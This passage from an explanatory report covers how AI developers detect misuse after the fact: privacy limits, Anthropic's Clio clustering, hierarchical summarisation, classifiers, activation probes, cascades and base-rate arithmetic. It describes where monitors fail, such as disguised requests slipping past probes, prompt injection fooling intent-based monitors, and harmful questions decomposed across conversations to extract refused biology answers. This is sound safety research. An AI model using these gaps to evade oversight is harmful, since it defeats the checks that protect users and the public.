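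Data-protection law also limits what companies can record. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires them to have a legal basis for processing personal data, to collect only what they need, and to keep it no longer than necessary. For abuse detection in the Gemini app, Google relies on "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people whose data it processes. Some of these people never used the product, such as a patient whose symptoms a doctor describes to it.

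The GDPR does not forbid this kind of monitoring, but it requires companies to justify how much data they keep and for how long. Businesses that use the models also have duties to their own customers. Companies told Anthropic that they would have to notify all their customers and update contracts before another vendor could store their data.

### What each protection costs in detection

The simplest protection is to collect less data, which lawyers call data minimisation. Google's rule, for example, is to log prompts only after a classifier flags something suspicious. This keeps most users' prompts out of the logs, but it also leaves out the earlier, innocent-looking requests that might have explained the suspicious one.

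Another option is to examine only the model's side of the conversation. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, did this to find replies that might harm a user's mental health, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. A small classifier screened the replies and a language model checked the ones it flagged. Averaged over eight kinds of behaviour, precision was 86% and recall 76%. The experiment did not cover misuse, or measure how much detection would improve if the system also scored users' messages. Ignoring those messages could make misuse much harder to detect, because users often reveal their purpose in them. For example, a translated letter may look harmless without the user's message mentioning that the sender's identity is false.

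Providers can also reduce text to a form that people cannot easily read. Google turns logs from one of its cloud models, a version of Gemini 4 with looser limits on cybersecurity work, into anonymised "shingles". The term normally means short overlapping runs of words or characters, which software can compare to find repeated text. But a paraphrase shares few shingles with the original, and an investigator who finds a match still needs to read the conversation to understand it.

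Aggregation protects individuals by reporting only patterns across many users. It can reveal a new type of fraud, but a provider can't ban the accounts responsible unless someone can trace the pattern back to them. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes separate versions of the company's grouping tool for this reason. The research version's results are anonymous, while a small number of staff can link the safety version's results to accounts.

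Limits on who may read conversations weaken monitoring less, because software can still scan everything, but they make it harder to find out what the software misses. To estimate recall, a developer needs to examine some conversations that the monitor did not flag. Reviewers can't do this if they may open only flagged ones. Under one of its privacy arrangements, OpenAI may keep a sample of requests along with flagged content, but only for automated review. This allows one model to check another, though both may make the same mistakes.

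Keeping records only briefly limits what a thief or a court can obtain, but it makes slow campaigns easy to miss. This matters little when all the evidence is in one conversation, since a system can score it and delete it the same day. That supports Anthropic's choice to require retention only for its most capable models, where it is most worried about long, sophisticated attacks. However, a patient fraudster may not need the most capable model, and the retention requirement doesn't cover the others.

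OpenAI and Anthropic are now trying to preserve conversation history for monitoring while leaving it under customers' control. In OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also lets customers hold the records. Its systems analyse a rolling window of traffic and send alerts to the customer's own staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees.

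Both designs suit cases of stolen credentials, because the customer knows best what its staff normally do and has a strong reason to respond. They work less well when exposing an attacker requires comparing records from several customers, or when the customer is the one misusing the model, since the alert then tips off the offender. OpenAI can still act on the category and severity it receives, but it cannot read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer chooses to share it.

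## Finding unexpected misuse by summarising and grouping conversations

Someone has to read conversations without a checklist to find kinds of misuse that nobody has listed. Staff can't read millions of messages a day, so Anthropic has language models read the conversations and sort them by subject. Analysts then look through the subjects.

The company's tool for this is Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Most research on the tool uses the older name.

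### How Clio groups conversations

Clio takes a sample of conversations and extracts attributes, called facets, from each one, such as the language, the number of turns or what the user wanted. Ordinary code counts the turns. For most other facets, a small, cheap language model reads the conversation and answers a set question, such as "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" The model is instructed to answer in at most two sentences, leave out names and other proper nouns, and assume neither good nor bad faith.

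The six conversations below are invented, and each comes from a different account. The summary of conversation A leaves out the flat's address and the guest's name, which the user gave.

| Conversation | Summary of the request | Position |
|---|---|---|
| A | Write an advert for a holiday flat and ask a guest to transfer the deposit | (8, 2) |
| B | Describe a seaside apartment and request payment by bank transfer | (9, 1) |
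| C | Translate a chalet advert and a request for advance payment | (7, 3) |
| D | Fix a script that crashes | (1, 9) |
| E | Explain an error message on a website | (2, 9) |
| F | Explain how to make a poison | (3, 6) |

Clio then turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The embedding model is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, even when they share few words. Clio's embeddings contain 768 numbers, but the table uses only two, which work like coordinates on a map.

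A standard method called k-means sorts the embeddings into k groups, or clusters. It places k centres, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. With k set to 2, conversations A, B and C form a cluster centred at (8, 2), and D, E and F form one centred at (2, 8). Conversation F has nothing to do with programming, but it joins the programming cluster because k-means must assign every conversation to a cluster and F is 2.2 units from that centre and 6.4 from the other.

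A real run can produce many thousands of clusters. Anthropic keeps the exact numbers secret because people could use them to work out how large a coordinated campaign can grow before it forms its own cluster.

A larger model then names and describes each cluster. It reads 50 random summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the name reflects what sets the cluster apart. The invented clusters might be named "Write holiday rental adverts that request advance payment" and "Fix programming errors". An analyst might well investigate the first, but would have no reason to look for anything about a poison in the second.

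Thousands of names are still too many to read, so Clio arranges them in a hierarchy. It embeds the names and descriptions, groups them into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters, and has a model propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. The model merges duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best category and renames the categories to match their contents. Clio repeats this until the top level is short enough to browse. For example, a three-level hierarchy might have 1,000 clusters at the bottom, 100 categories in the middle and 10 at the top. The rental cluster might end up under "Write advertising copy", within "Marketing and sales".

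When Anthropic uses Clio for research, Clio filters the results further before anyone sees them. It first drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. A minimum of three accounts would keep both invented clusters but remove conversation F if it had formed a cluster by itself. Another model then rates each description from 1 to 5 for privacy and removes any that could identify a person or small group, such as one that mentions the flat's address.

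### Accuracy, privacy and cost

Anthropic tested whether Clio identifies topics correctly by running it on conversations whose topics the researchers already knew. They chose 20 broad topics, and Claude divided them into narrower ones, wrote requests in 15 languages and continued each conversation as if it were answering a real user. Clio grouped the resulting 19,476 conversations without access to the topics. The researchers then gave it the 20 topic names and had it assign each cluster to one of them. Anthropic reports that 94% of conversations ended up under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

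In a similar test with 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84%. Anthropic thinks this is partly because Claude was reluctant to write conversations on these topics, which made the test data worse, and partly because some topics overlapped.

These results are good evidence that Clio can sort common subjects, but weaker evidence that it can find unexpected misuse, because each topic had around 1,000 conversations on average and the researchers supplied the broad topics for the final step. A new kind of fraud might involve 20 conversations and fit none of those topics.

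Anthropic's staff also checked Clio's output on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and the main fault was that summaries of long conversations left out some of the user's requests. About 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster.

In the privacy test, a model checked each stage of a run on 5,000 conversations for identifying details. It found them in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The model had been right on 98% of a separate set of 1,237 examples.

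Outside researchers have since challenged that result. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the invented patient chats it targeted. Anthropic considers such an attack impractical against the real system. At its request, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from one set of results and could not. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. The dispute matters most for results that Anthropic publishes, because results from misuse investigations stay inside the company, with staff who already have permission to open the conversations.

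Clio is cheap to run on ordinary chats. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that analysing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for extracting facets. The estimate assumed 1,000 tokens per conversation, but the record of an AI agent's work can be far longer. At the same prices, reading 100,000 records of 100,000 tokens each would cost about $2,500.

### What Anthropic found

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it keeps clusters linked to accounts and switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit. Staff review the accounts before banning anyone, because a cluster may include innocent users.

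In September 2024, Clio revealed a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, and removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure. Clio also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

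Several of these operations varied their wording enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their conversations because the meaning was similar. They are convincing examples of misuse that checking conversations one at a time would miss, but they were also large and repetitive, which made them the easiest kind for clustering to find.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it was unsure what to expect. In October 2024, it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it then ran Clio on a sample of conversations in which Claude did so. It says the results helped it refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but it doesn't name any new harm it found this way.

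In the months before the 2024 US election, a model picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped them. Many clusters were harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Anthropic staff investigated a few and removed some accounts. Most of the election activity they stopped was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which the company's rules prohibit.

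Clio can also show where existing classifiers go wrong. Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, from 1 to 5. It then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that its classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed (correlation 0.71), and the clusters where they differed pointed to likely classifier mistakes.

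The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs, programmers asking about network security, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31% of conversations, though some of the others may not have broken the rules.

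This method finds errors only where the rating and the classifier disagree. If a user disguises a request well enough to get past both, the cluster shows no disagreement.

Researchers who are not looking for misuse may also find it. In spring 2026, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic says that some of the resulting categories described prohibited activity, and that it passes such findings to its Safeguards team, which deals with misuse. The team receives only the aggregated data, so it learns about the pattern but not which accounts to investigate.

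### Summarising one account at a time

Clio compares many users. To examine one user's history closely, Anthropic built a separate system, called hierarchical summarisation, when it released Claude's computer-use feature.

The system first summarises each interaction, meaning one prompt and the model's reply, including any screenshots. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, which the summary reduces to a few hundred. The summary records what the user seemed to want and any real-world effects. A model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from a single user, and writes a report on the overall pattern.

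Compression makes this possible. If an account has 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each, the full record is 30 million tokens, far more than the model could read at once. Summaries of 300 tokens each reduce that to 90,000 tokens. A report on a click farm could therefore show repetition that would not be visible in any single summary.

The report also gives the account a harm level and cites the interactions that support its conclusions. A reviewer starts with the report and, if it seems to describe misuse, reads the cited prompts and a random sample of others. The random sample helps because the model chose the citations and might have picked unrepresentative ones.

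The instructions list known harms but also tell the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. Sumers and colleagues say the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the list did not cover. This is the clearest example of the system finding something its designers had not specified, although a capable model could recognise the danger without a list.

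Reviewers compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% of them accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% complete enough. The team also measured how well the account-level reports agreed with human judgement, but published no figures. Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. There may have been little serious misuse of the new feature, or the system may have missed it.

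By August 2025, Anthropic was also using hierarchical summarisation to look for harmful cyber activity. It said the method could help spot automated influence operations, where each post may look harmless on its own.

### Versions built by others

Other developers have reproduced Clio's basic method. *Kura*, by the developer jxnl, is an open-source library that clusters a chatbot's conversations to show what its users need. *Local LLM Version of Anthropic's Hierarchical Conversation Clusterer* (Phylliida, 2025) describes a replication that had processed about 400,000 conversations with Qwen 3 8B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. A company with a modest chatbot could therefore do similar monitoring itself. Neither project tests Anthropic's findings about misuse, which would require access to Claude's records.

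Google's researchers have concentrated on privacy. Clio relies on language models to leave out personal details, and nobody can prove that they always will. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a simplified copy of Clio and a second system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. The guarantee limits how much any one conversation can affect the results. For every possible result,

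P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

where δ is normally tiny. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1, including the conversation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ.

Urania achieves this by adding random noise to the clustering and to the counts, and by writing its descriptions only from common keywords on a fixed list. Stronger privacy greatly reduces how much it finds. When Liu and colleagues moved from their weakest privacy setting to their strongest, the share of the ordinary system's topics that Urania also found fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300.

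Newer work may reduce that drawback. *SHIP* (2026) compares several methods with the same kind of guarantee, and improves on Urania's procedure by adding a hierarchy. Google has also used Urania on real traffic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations with ε at no more than 0.04. It studied what people used image generation for, and did not look for misuse.

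### Where grouping fails

A single dangerous user is very hard to find by clustering, and Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for an isolated case of extreme misuse. If the poison request in the invented example formed its own cluster, a minimum cluster size would remove it. Switching off the minimum doesn't help if the request has joined the programming cluster, because that cluster's name gives no sign of it. Using more clusters makes the request more likely to stand out, but gives analysts more to read. At 100 conversations per cluster, a million conversations produce 10,000 descriptions.

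Sampling makes this worse. If Clio analyses a random 1% of conversations, a lone request has a 1% chance of being included. A campaign with 200 conversations would contribute about two, which are unlikely to form their own cluster. Hierarchical summarisation works better for a lone user because it examines each account's history, but the developer must pay to summarise all of that history.

Summaries also lose information that an investigator might need. Clio assigns each conversation to only one cluster for a given question, and Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics. A harmful request in the middle of a long conversation about cooking could end up in a cluster about recipes. Leaving out proper nouns protects privacy, but it also removes the name of the bank a fraudster is impersonating or the website a group is attacking. Anthropic mentions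 only the minimum sizes and the audit as protections it removes for safety work, so these names are probably missing from that work too. And if a user lies about their purpose, the summary may repeat the lie.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the descriptions also tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions favour names that describe harmful behaviour clearly. The model may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If the model is asked what went wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. In research runs, nobody can read the conversations to check the descriptions. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading descriptions.

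Cluster sizes are an unreliable measure of how common misuse is, because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. If a cluster about rental fraud doubles in size from one month to the next, the fraud may have grown, or k-means may have drawn the boundaries differently. Anthropic recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

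Better models may fix some of these faults, but the conflict between protecting individuals and finding them will remain. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured part of this trade-off by planting fake personal details in 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster descriptions quoted users directly, details leaked from 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. Removing recognisable details and dropping clusters with fewer than 25 conversations stopped the leaks, but cut the number of clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted details, so they were probably very small. The minimum size therefore kept most of the conversations but removed two-fifths of the subjects, and unfamiliar kinds of misuse are likely to start among the rare subjects.

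With differential privacy, the limit follows from the definition. Say a report has a 1% chance of mentioning poison when nobody has asked about it. If one user then asks in a single conversation, that chance can rise to about 2.7% with an ε of 1, ignoring δ, but only to about 1.04% with Google's ε of 0.04. At Google's setting, the report is almost equally likely to mention poison whether or not the request exists, so it cannot be used to detect that request.

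Anthropic avoids this limit by not relying on aggregation to protect users when it looks for misuse. Clio still reduces the number of conversations that staff need to read, but in these investigations the company protects users by controlling which employees can see the results.

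## Scoring conversations for misuse, and the problem of rare events

Once a developer knows about a kind of misuse, it can check every conversation for it instead of waiting for a suspicious cluster to appear. It usually gives each conversation a score and passes the highest-scoring ones to a slower check or a person. Some of these detectors now take little compute and are fairly accurate. But serious misuse is so rare that even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

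### How detectors produce a score

A text classifier is usually a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless conversations. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, are small Claude models trained on artificial conversations, using a written set of rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a classifier is fast, but it may not recognise misuse that differs from its training examples, and changing the rules usually means retraining it.

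A language-model judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions about what to look for. The developer can change the policy by editing the instructions, and the judge can give reasons for its answer, but it costs much more. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which compared detectors of cyberattack requests, checking all traffic with a judge as capable as the main model could double the cost.

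Anthropic has found a way to use a judge with less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Claude assesses its own conversation after each reply. Following a short instruction, Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. The computer still holds the intermediate results from processing the conversation, so the assessment takes only a few extra tokens.

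On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger judge flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed. However, a prompt that misleads Claude about a request could also distort its assessment.

An activation probe works on activations, the long list of numbers that a model produces as it processes each token. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

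s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and constant so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones low. The main model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds very little work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized model, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate text model.

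The probe must then turn many token scores into one score for the conversation. Suppose a prompt of 100,000 tokens contains a harmful passage of 100 tokens that score +5 each, while all the others score −1. The average is −0.99, so the prompt looks harmless. Taking the highest score instead would reveal the passage, but a single stray token could cause a false alarm, and this is more likely in a long conversation.

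Google's researchers tested probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. A probe that averaged the scores missed 99% of attacks, while one that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of harmless prompts. The probe they selected takes weighted averages over runs of ten tokens and uses the highest average. It missed 3% of attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts.

Probes have improved quickly. In 2025 Anthropic found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the main model. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But developers train each probe on one model's activations, so a new model generally needs a new probe. To use a probe after a conversation has ended, the developer must either save the probe's scores when the model replies or run the text through the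 model again.

### Combining cheap and expensive checks

In a cascade, a check that uses little compute examines everything and sends a small share to one that uses more. In the final system of *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a probe sent about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic to a text classifier, and the two together flagged 0.05%. This safeguard works in real time, but post hoc monitoring can use the same arrangement with people as the last stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a similar sequence for detecting misconduct by the company's own models, starting with probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, investigating agents and finally people.

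Cascades differ in how much they rely on the cheap check. Google's version accepts the probe's answer when its score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to a judge. With about 8% of prompts going to the judge, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or the judge alone, although the margins of error were wide. It cost about one-fiftieth as much as using the judge for everything.

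In the cascade that Akpinar and colleagues used on chatbot replies, both the classifier and the judge had to flag a reply. Compared with the judge alone, this raised precision by about six percentage points but lowered recall by about two, because replies that the classifier did not flag never reached the judge. The classifier cut the judge's work by 73% on their test data, which they had filled with likely examples, and by 97% on a collection of real chats. Cascades therefore reduce the judge's work most when the behaviour is rare.

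### When almost every conversation is innocent

Suppose that 10 million conversations contain 100 cases of a serious kind of misuse, a base rate of 0.001%. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless conversations. Precision is 0.09%, so reviewers would have to open about 1,100 flagged conversations for each real case. At ten minutes each, reviewing every flagged conversation would take eight people about a year.

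Now suppose a second judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate examines only the flagged conversations. It keeps 81 of the 90 real cases and about 100 of the 100,000 false alerts. Precision rises to about 45%, and people can read the remaining 181 conversations in around 30 hours. However, the judge misses nine of the real cases, so overall recall falls to 81%.

In general, if r is recall, f is the false-positive rate and b is the base rate,

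precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The table uses this formula with the same two checks and different amounts of misuse.

| Misuse cases in 10 million conversations | Precision after the classifier | Precision after the classifier and the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 8% | 99% |
| 100,000 | 48% | over 99% |

A single check may be enough for common misuse such as spam, but not for rare misuse such as attempts to build weapons. A monitor with memory across sessions can combine weak signals from one account, but it is also more likely to flag active users wrongly. With a 1% false-positive rate per conversation and independent errors, an innocent user with 100 conversations has a 63% chance of at least one flag.

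The two-stage calculation also assumes independent errors, meaning that the judge is no more likely to be wrong about a conversation that the classifier got wrong. This is optimistic, because the innocent conversations that the classifier flags tend to resemble misuse, such as those of a security team testing its own network. In Google's comparison, a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions. If the judge in the example wrongly confirmed 14% of the false alerts, about 14,000 would remain instead of 100, and precision would be 0.6%.

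Recall could be higher than the calculation suggests. If the classifier catches mainly obvious cases, the judge may confirm nearly all of them, which would keep overall recall close to 90%. But the judge might then also miss most of the cases that the classifier missed, so having it read everything would help little.

Detectors that work in different ways may share fewer errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compared detectors' scores on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. A probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. This is good evidence that probes and text classifiers miss different attacks, but it doesn't show that they raise false alarms about different innocent users, which a cascade needs for high precision.

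When Google's researchers set their detector's thresholds, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless security questions. A developer using the same detector to review conversations afterward could reasonably accept more false alarms.

### What AUC measures

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its AUC, or area under the curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold loosens. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful record scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose three harmful records score 9, 7 and 4, while four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. The harmful record scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, so AUC is about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

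AUC does not depend on the base rate, so researchers can calculate it from a test set with a much higher share of misuse than real traffic. But a monitor with a high AUC can still perform poorly when misuse is rare. For example, a monitor has an AUC of 0.95 if it scores every case of misuse above 95% of innocent conversations and below the other 5%. A reviewer who started with the highest scores would still have to read about 500,000 of the 10 million conversations before reaching any misuse.

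The same problem can affect comparisons between real detectors. Alfano and colleagues tested Reflection AI's probe and three language-model judges on 1,750 separate cybersecurity requests. The probe had the highest AUC, but all three judges outperformed it when the researchers counted only thresholds with false-positive rates below 10%.

### Recognising misuse and recognising it in time

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work. In some, the user split a harmful goal into smaller tasks. In others, a third party hid an instruction in material the agent read, such as an email (an attack known as prompt injection). The transcripts also included harmless tasks and cases in which the agent refused to continue.

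The monitors scored each transcript as it unfolded. Some judged what the messages asked for, while "action-framed" monitors judged what the agent did. The table gives results for two monitors that used the same language model and saw the whole conversation so far. Recall and timing were measured with false alarms allowed on up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judged | Type of attack | AUC | Recall | First flag in the harm window |
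|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions | Decomposition | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| The agent's actions | Prompt injection | 0.99 | over 99% | 95% |
| The intent of the requests | Decomposition | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The intent of the requests | Prompt injection | 0.52 | None within the 10% limit | None within the 10% limit |

On decomposed tasks, action-framed monitors first raised a flag during the harm window in only 33% to 50% of harmful transcripts. This window runs from the first harmful step to the completion of the attack. Most of the other flags came too early, often in response to preparatory steps. Of the 21 early flags the researchers inspected, one came before anything harmful had happened.

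An early flag is a serious fault in a real-time safeguard because it can stop innocent work. It matters less in post hoc monitoring, since the reviewer still opens the right conversation and can read to the end. Another weakness in the study also matters less there. When the agent refused the first harmful step, action-framed monitors built on most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts. These count as false positives in the benchmark, but an analyst may want to know about the attempted misuse.

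The high AUCs are weaker evidence about real misuse. One model wrote the agent's side of every transcript, language models marked where the harm began on decomposed tasks, and the benchmark does not test monitors against people trying to evade them. Pramod and colleagues also chose thresholds on the same records they used to report results. When they chose thresholds on separate records for one of the models, the share of correctly timed flags on decomposed tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average. A 10% false-positive rate would produce a million false alerts in 10 million conversations, so a large service would need a much stricter threshold.

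### An activation probe at scale

The results for Alfano and colleagues' probe show how much a score can depend on the threshold and on what the researchers count. They trained the probe on more than a million chunks of agents' records, each containing one request, action or explanation. The table compares it with the Kimi K3 text monitor, first on chunks and then on whole traces. Each limit in the table is the largest share of harmless validation traces that a monitor was allowed to flag.

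| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% limit | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% limit | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful traces flagged, 5% limit | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful traces flagged, 1% limit | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% limit, the probe was only slightly better than Kimi K3 when whole traces were scored, because Kimi K3 usually flagged some part of a harmful trace even if it missed others. A real-time safeguard needs to find the harmful part, but in post hoc monitoring, one flag anywhere can be enough to bring a trace to a reviewer. The two monitors would be about equally useful for post hoc monitoring at this limit. At the stricter limit, which is closer to what a large service would need, the probe still had a clear advantage.

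On the test data, the 5% setting flagged 5.44% of harmless traces. At that rate, 10 million harmless sessions would produce 544,000 false alerts. If there were also 100 harmful sessions, the probe would flag about 94 of them, and only about one flag in 5,800 would be correct.

The actual number of false alerts would depend heavily on what people use the model for. At the same setting, the probe flagged 6.9% of harmless traces from deployment data but only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. In 10 million sessions, those rates would produce about 690,000 and 56,000 false alerts. Kimi K3 flagged only one of the coding sessions, although it scored whole sessions instead of monitoring them continuously.

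If a monitor catches 90 of the 100 misuse cases in 10 million conversations, at least half its flags will be correct only if it raises no more than 90 false alerts. That is about one for every 110,000 innocent conversations, a rate too low to measure with a test on a few thousand sessions. Even if a monitor flags none of 3,217 harmless sessions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 0.12%, or 12,000 false alerts in 10 million conversations. Live traffic gives a better estimate because nearly all of it is innocent, so a monitor's false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic it flags.

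The study's labels also came from a language-model judge. It left a chunk unlabelled when its answers did not settle whether the chunk was harmful, so the test excluded some of the most ambiguous cases. The probe was trained on the same judge's labels, while Kimi K3 was given a prompt, which may explain part of the probe's lead. Many of the supposedly harmless chunks that the probe flagged in harmful traces appeared to contain harmful content when the researchers examined them.

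### Estimating the misuse that nobody flagged

A developer can measure precision by reviewing what a monitor flags. To measure recall, it also has to know how many cases the monitor missed, and nobody has labelled those. When Akpinar and colleagues tried their detectors on other collections of conversations, they checked only flagged replies, so they could not estimate recall.

A second monitor can reveal only some of the misuse that the first one missed. The 78% figure for Claude's self-assessment, for example, is a share of what another classifier flagged, so it leaves out misuse that both missed. If two monitors made independent errors, we could estimate the total from their overlap. Suppose one finds 60 confirmed cases, the other finds 50, and 40 of these are the same. The second monitor found two-thirds of the first one's cases, so its 50 cases should be about two-thirds of the total.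 The total would then be about 75, including five cases that both monitors missed. In practice, both are likely to miss the same well-disguised cases, so the true total is probably higher.

Reviewers can look for missed cases by reading a random sample of unflagged conversations. In the earlier example, the classifier missed ten cases among about 9.9 million unflagged conversations. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these would have a 99% chance of finding none of the ten. By the 3/n rule, finding none would show only that the rate of missed misuse is probably below 3 in 10,000, so there could still be almost 3,000 missed cases and recall could be as low as 3%. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of the ten cases, reviewers would have to read about 2.6 million conversations.

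Random audits work much better for common misuse. If the monitor had missed 10,000 spam conversations, the same audit would find about ten. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem that estimates from random sampling, though unbiased, vary widely when errors are rare.

Auditors can improve on this by sampling more heavily where they expect errors, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, concentrated its checks on reports with uncertain scores. It checked only 25 of the 1,467 reports in one low-scoring group, so each checked report represented almost 59 reports.

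Suppose an AI developer takes the 10,000 unflagged conversations that scored closest to the threshold, reviews 2,500 of them, and finds two cases of misuse. Each represents four conversations, so the estimate for that group is eight. The developer also reviews 2,500 of the remaining 9.89 million unflagged conversations and finds nothing. A single case there would have represented almost 4,000, so the total number of missed cases is still very uncertain. This kind of sampling helps most when missed misuse scores just below the threshold, but a well-disguised request may score as low as an innocent one.

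Finding enough examples can be hard even in a small study. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimated recall by having people review both flagged and unflagged transcripts. They had trouble reaching their target of 100 confirmed violations, and the estimates had wide margins of error.

With planted test cases, testers can estimate a monitor's recall without searching real traffic for rare misuse. They create examples of misuse, mix them with ordinary traffic and count how many of the examples the monitor flags. If it flags 180 of 200, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. When the reviewers don't know which conversations are planted, the exercise also tests whether they recognise misuse that the monitor has flagged.

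But the result applies only to misuse that resembles the planted cases. The probe that Google's researchers selected missed 9% of plain cyberattack requests and 42% of requests that another model had disguised. Artificial cases can also be too easy to detect. At the 1% setting, Reflection AI's probe flagged 92% of harmful traces from an artificial campaign but only 73% of those from deployment data. A developer that planted only the artificial traces would have overestimated recall by almost 20 percentage points. Even the 73% covers only misuse that the labelling judge recognised.

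Developers therefore have reason to use planted cases and audits together. OpenAI, for example, tests its monitors of model misconduct on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current traffic. Reports from victims, other companies or the police are a further check because they do not depend on the monitor's scores. If a developer traced ten reported cases to its service and found that its monitor had flagged only four, it would have good reason to doubt a recall estimate of 90%, even though the misuse outsiders notice may not be typical.

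## Connecting activity across sessions and accounts

A detector can score every conversation correctly and still miss a decomposed project, in which someone asks for each harmless-looking part in a new conversation or from another account. A provider that uses stateful monitoring to find such a project has to work out which requests belong together.

### What separate conversations hide

Models are much more willing to answer the parts of a harmful question than the whole. Brown and colleagues tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions, chosen because safety-trained models refused them. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% correctly when asked directly. A weaker model did little better than guessing on its own, but it reached 51% by asking GPT-5 for help with innocent-looking parts of each question.

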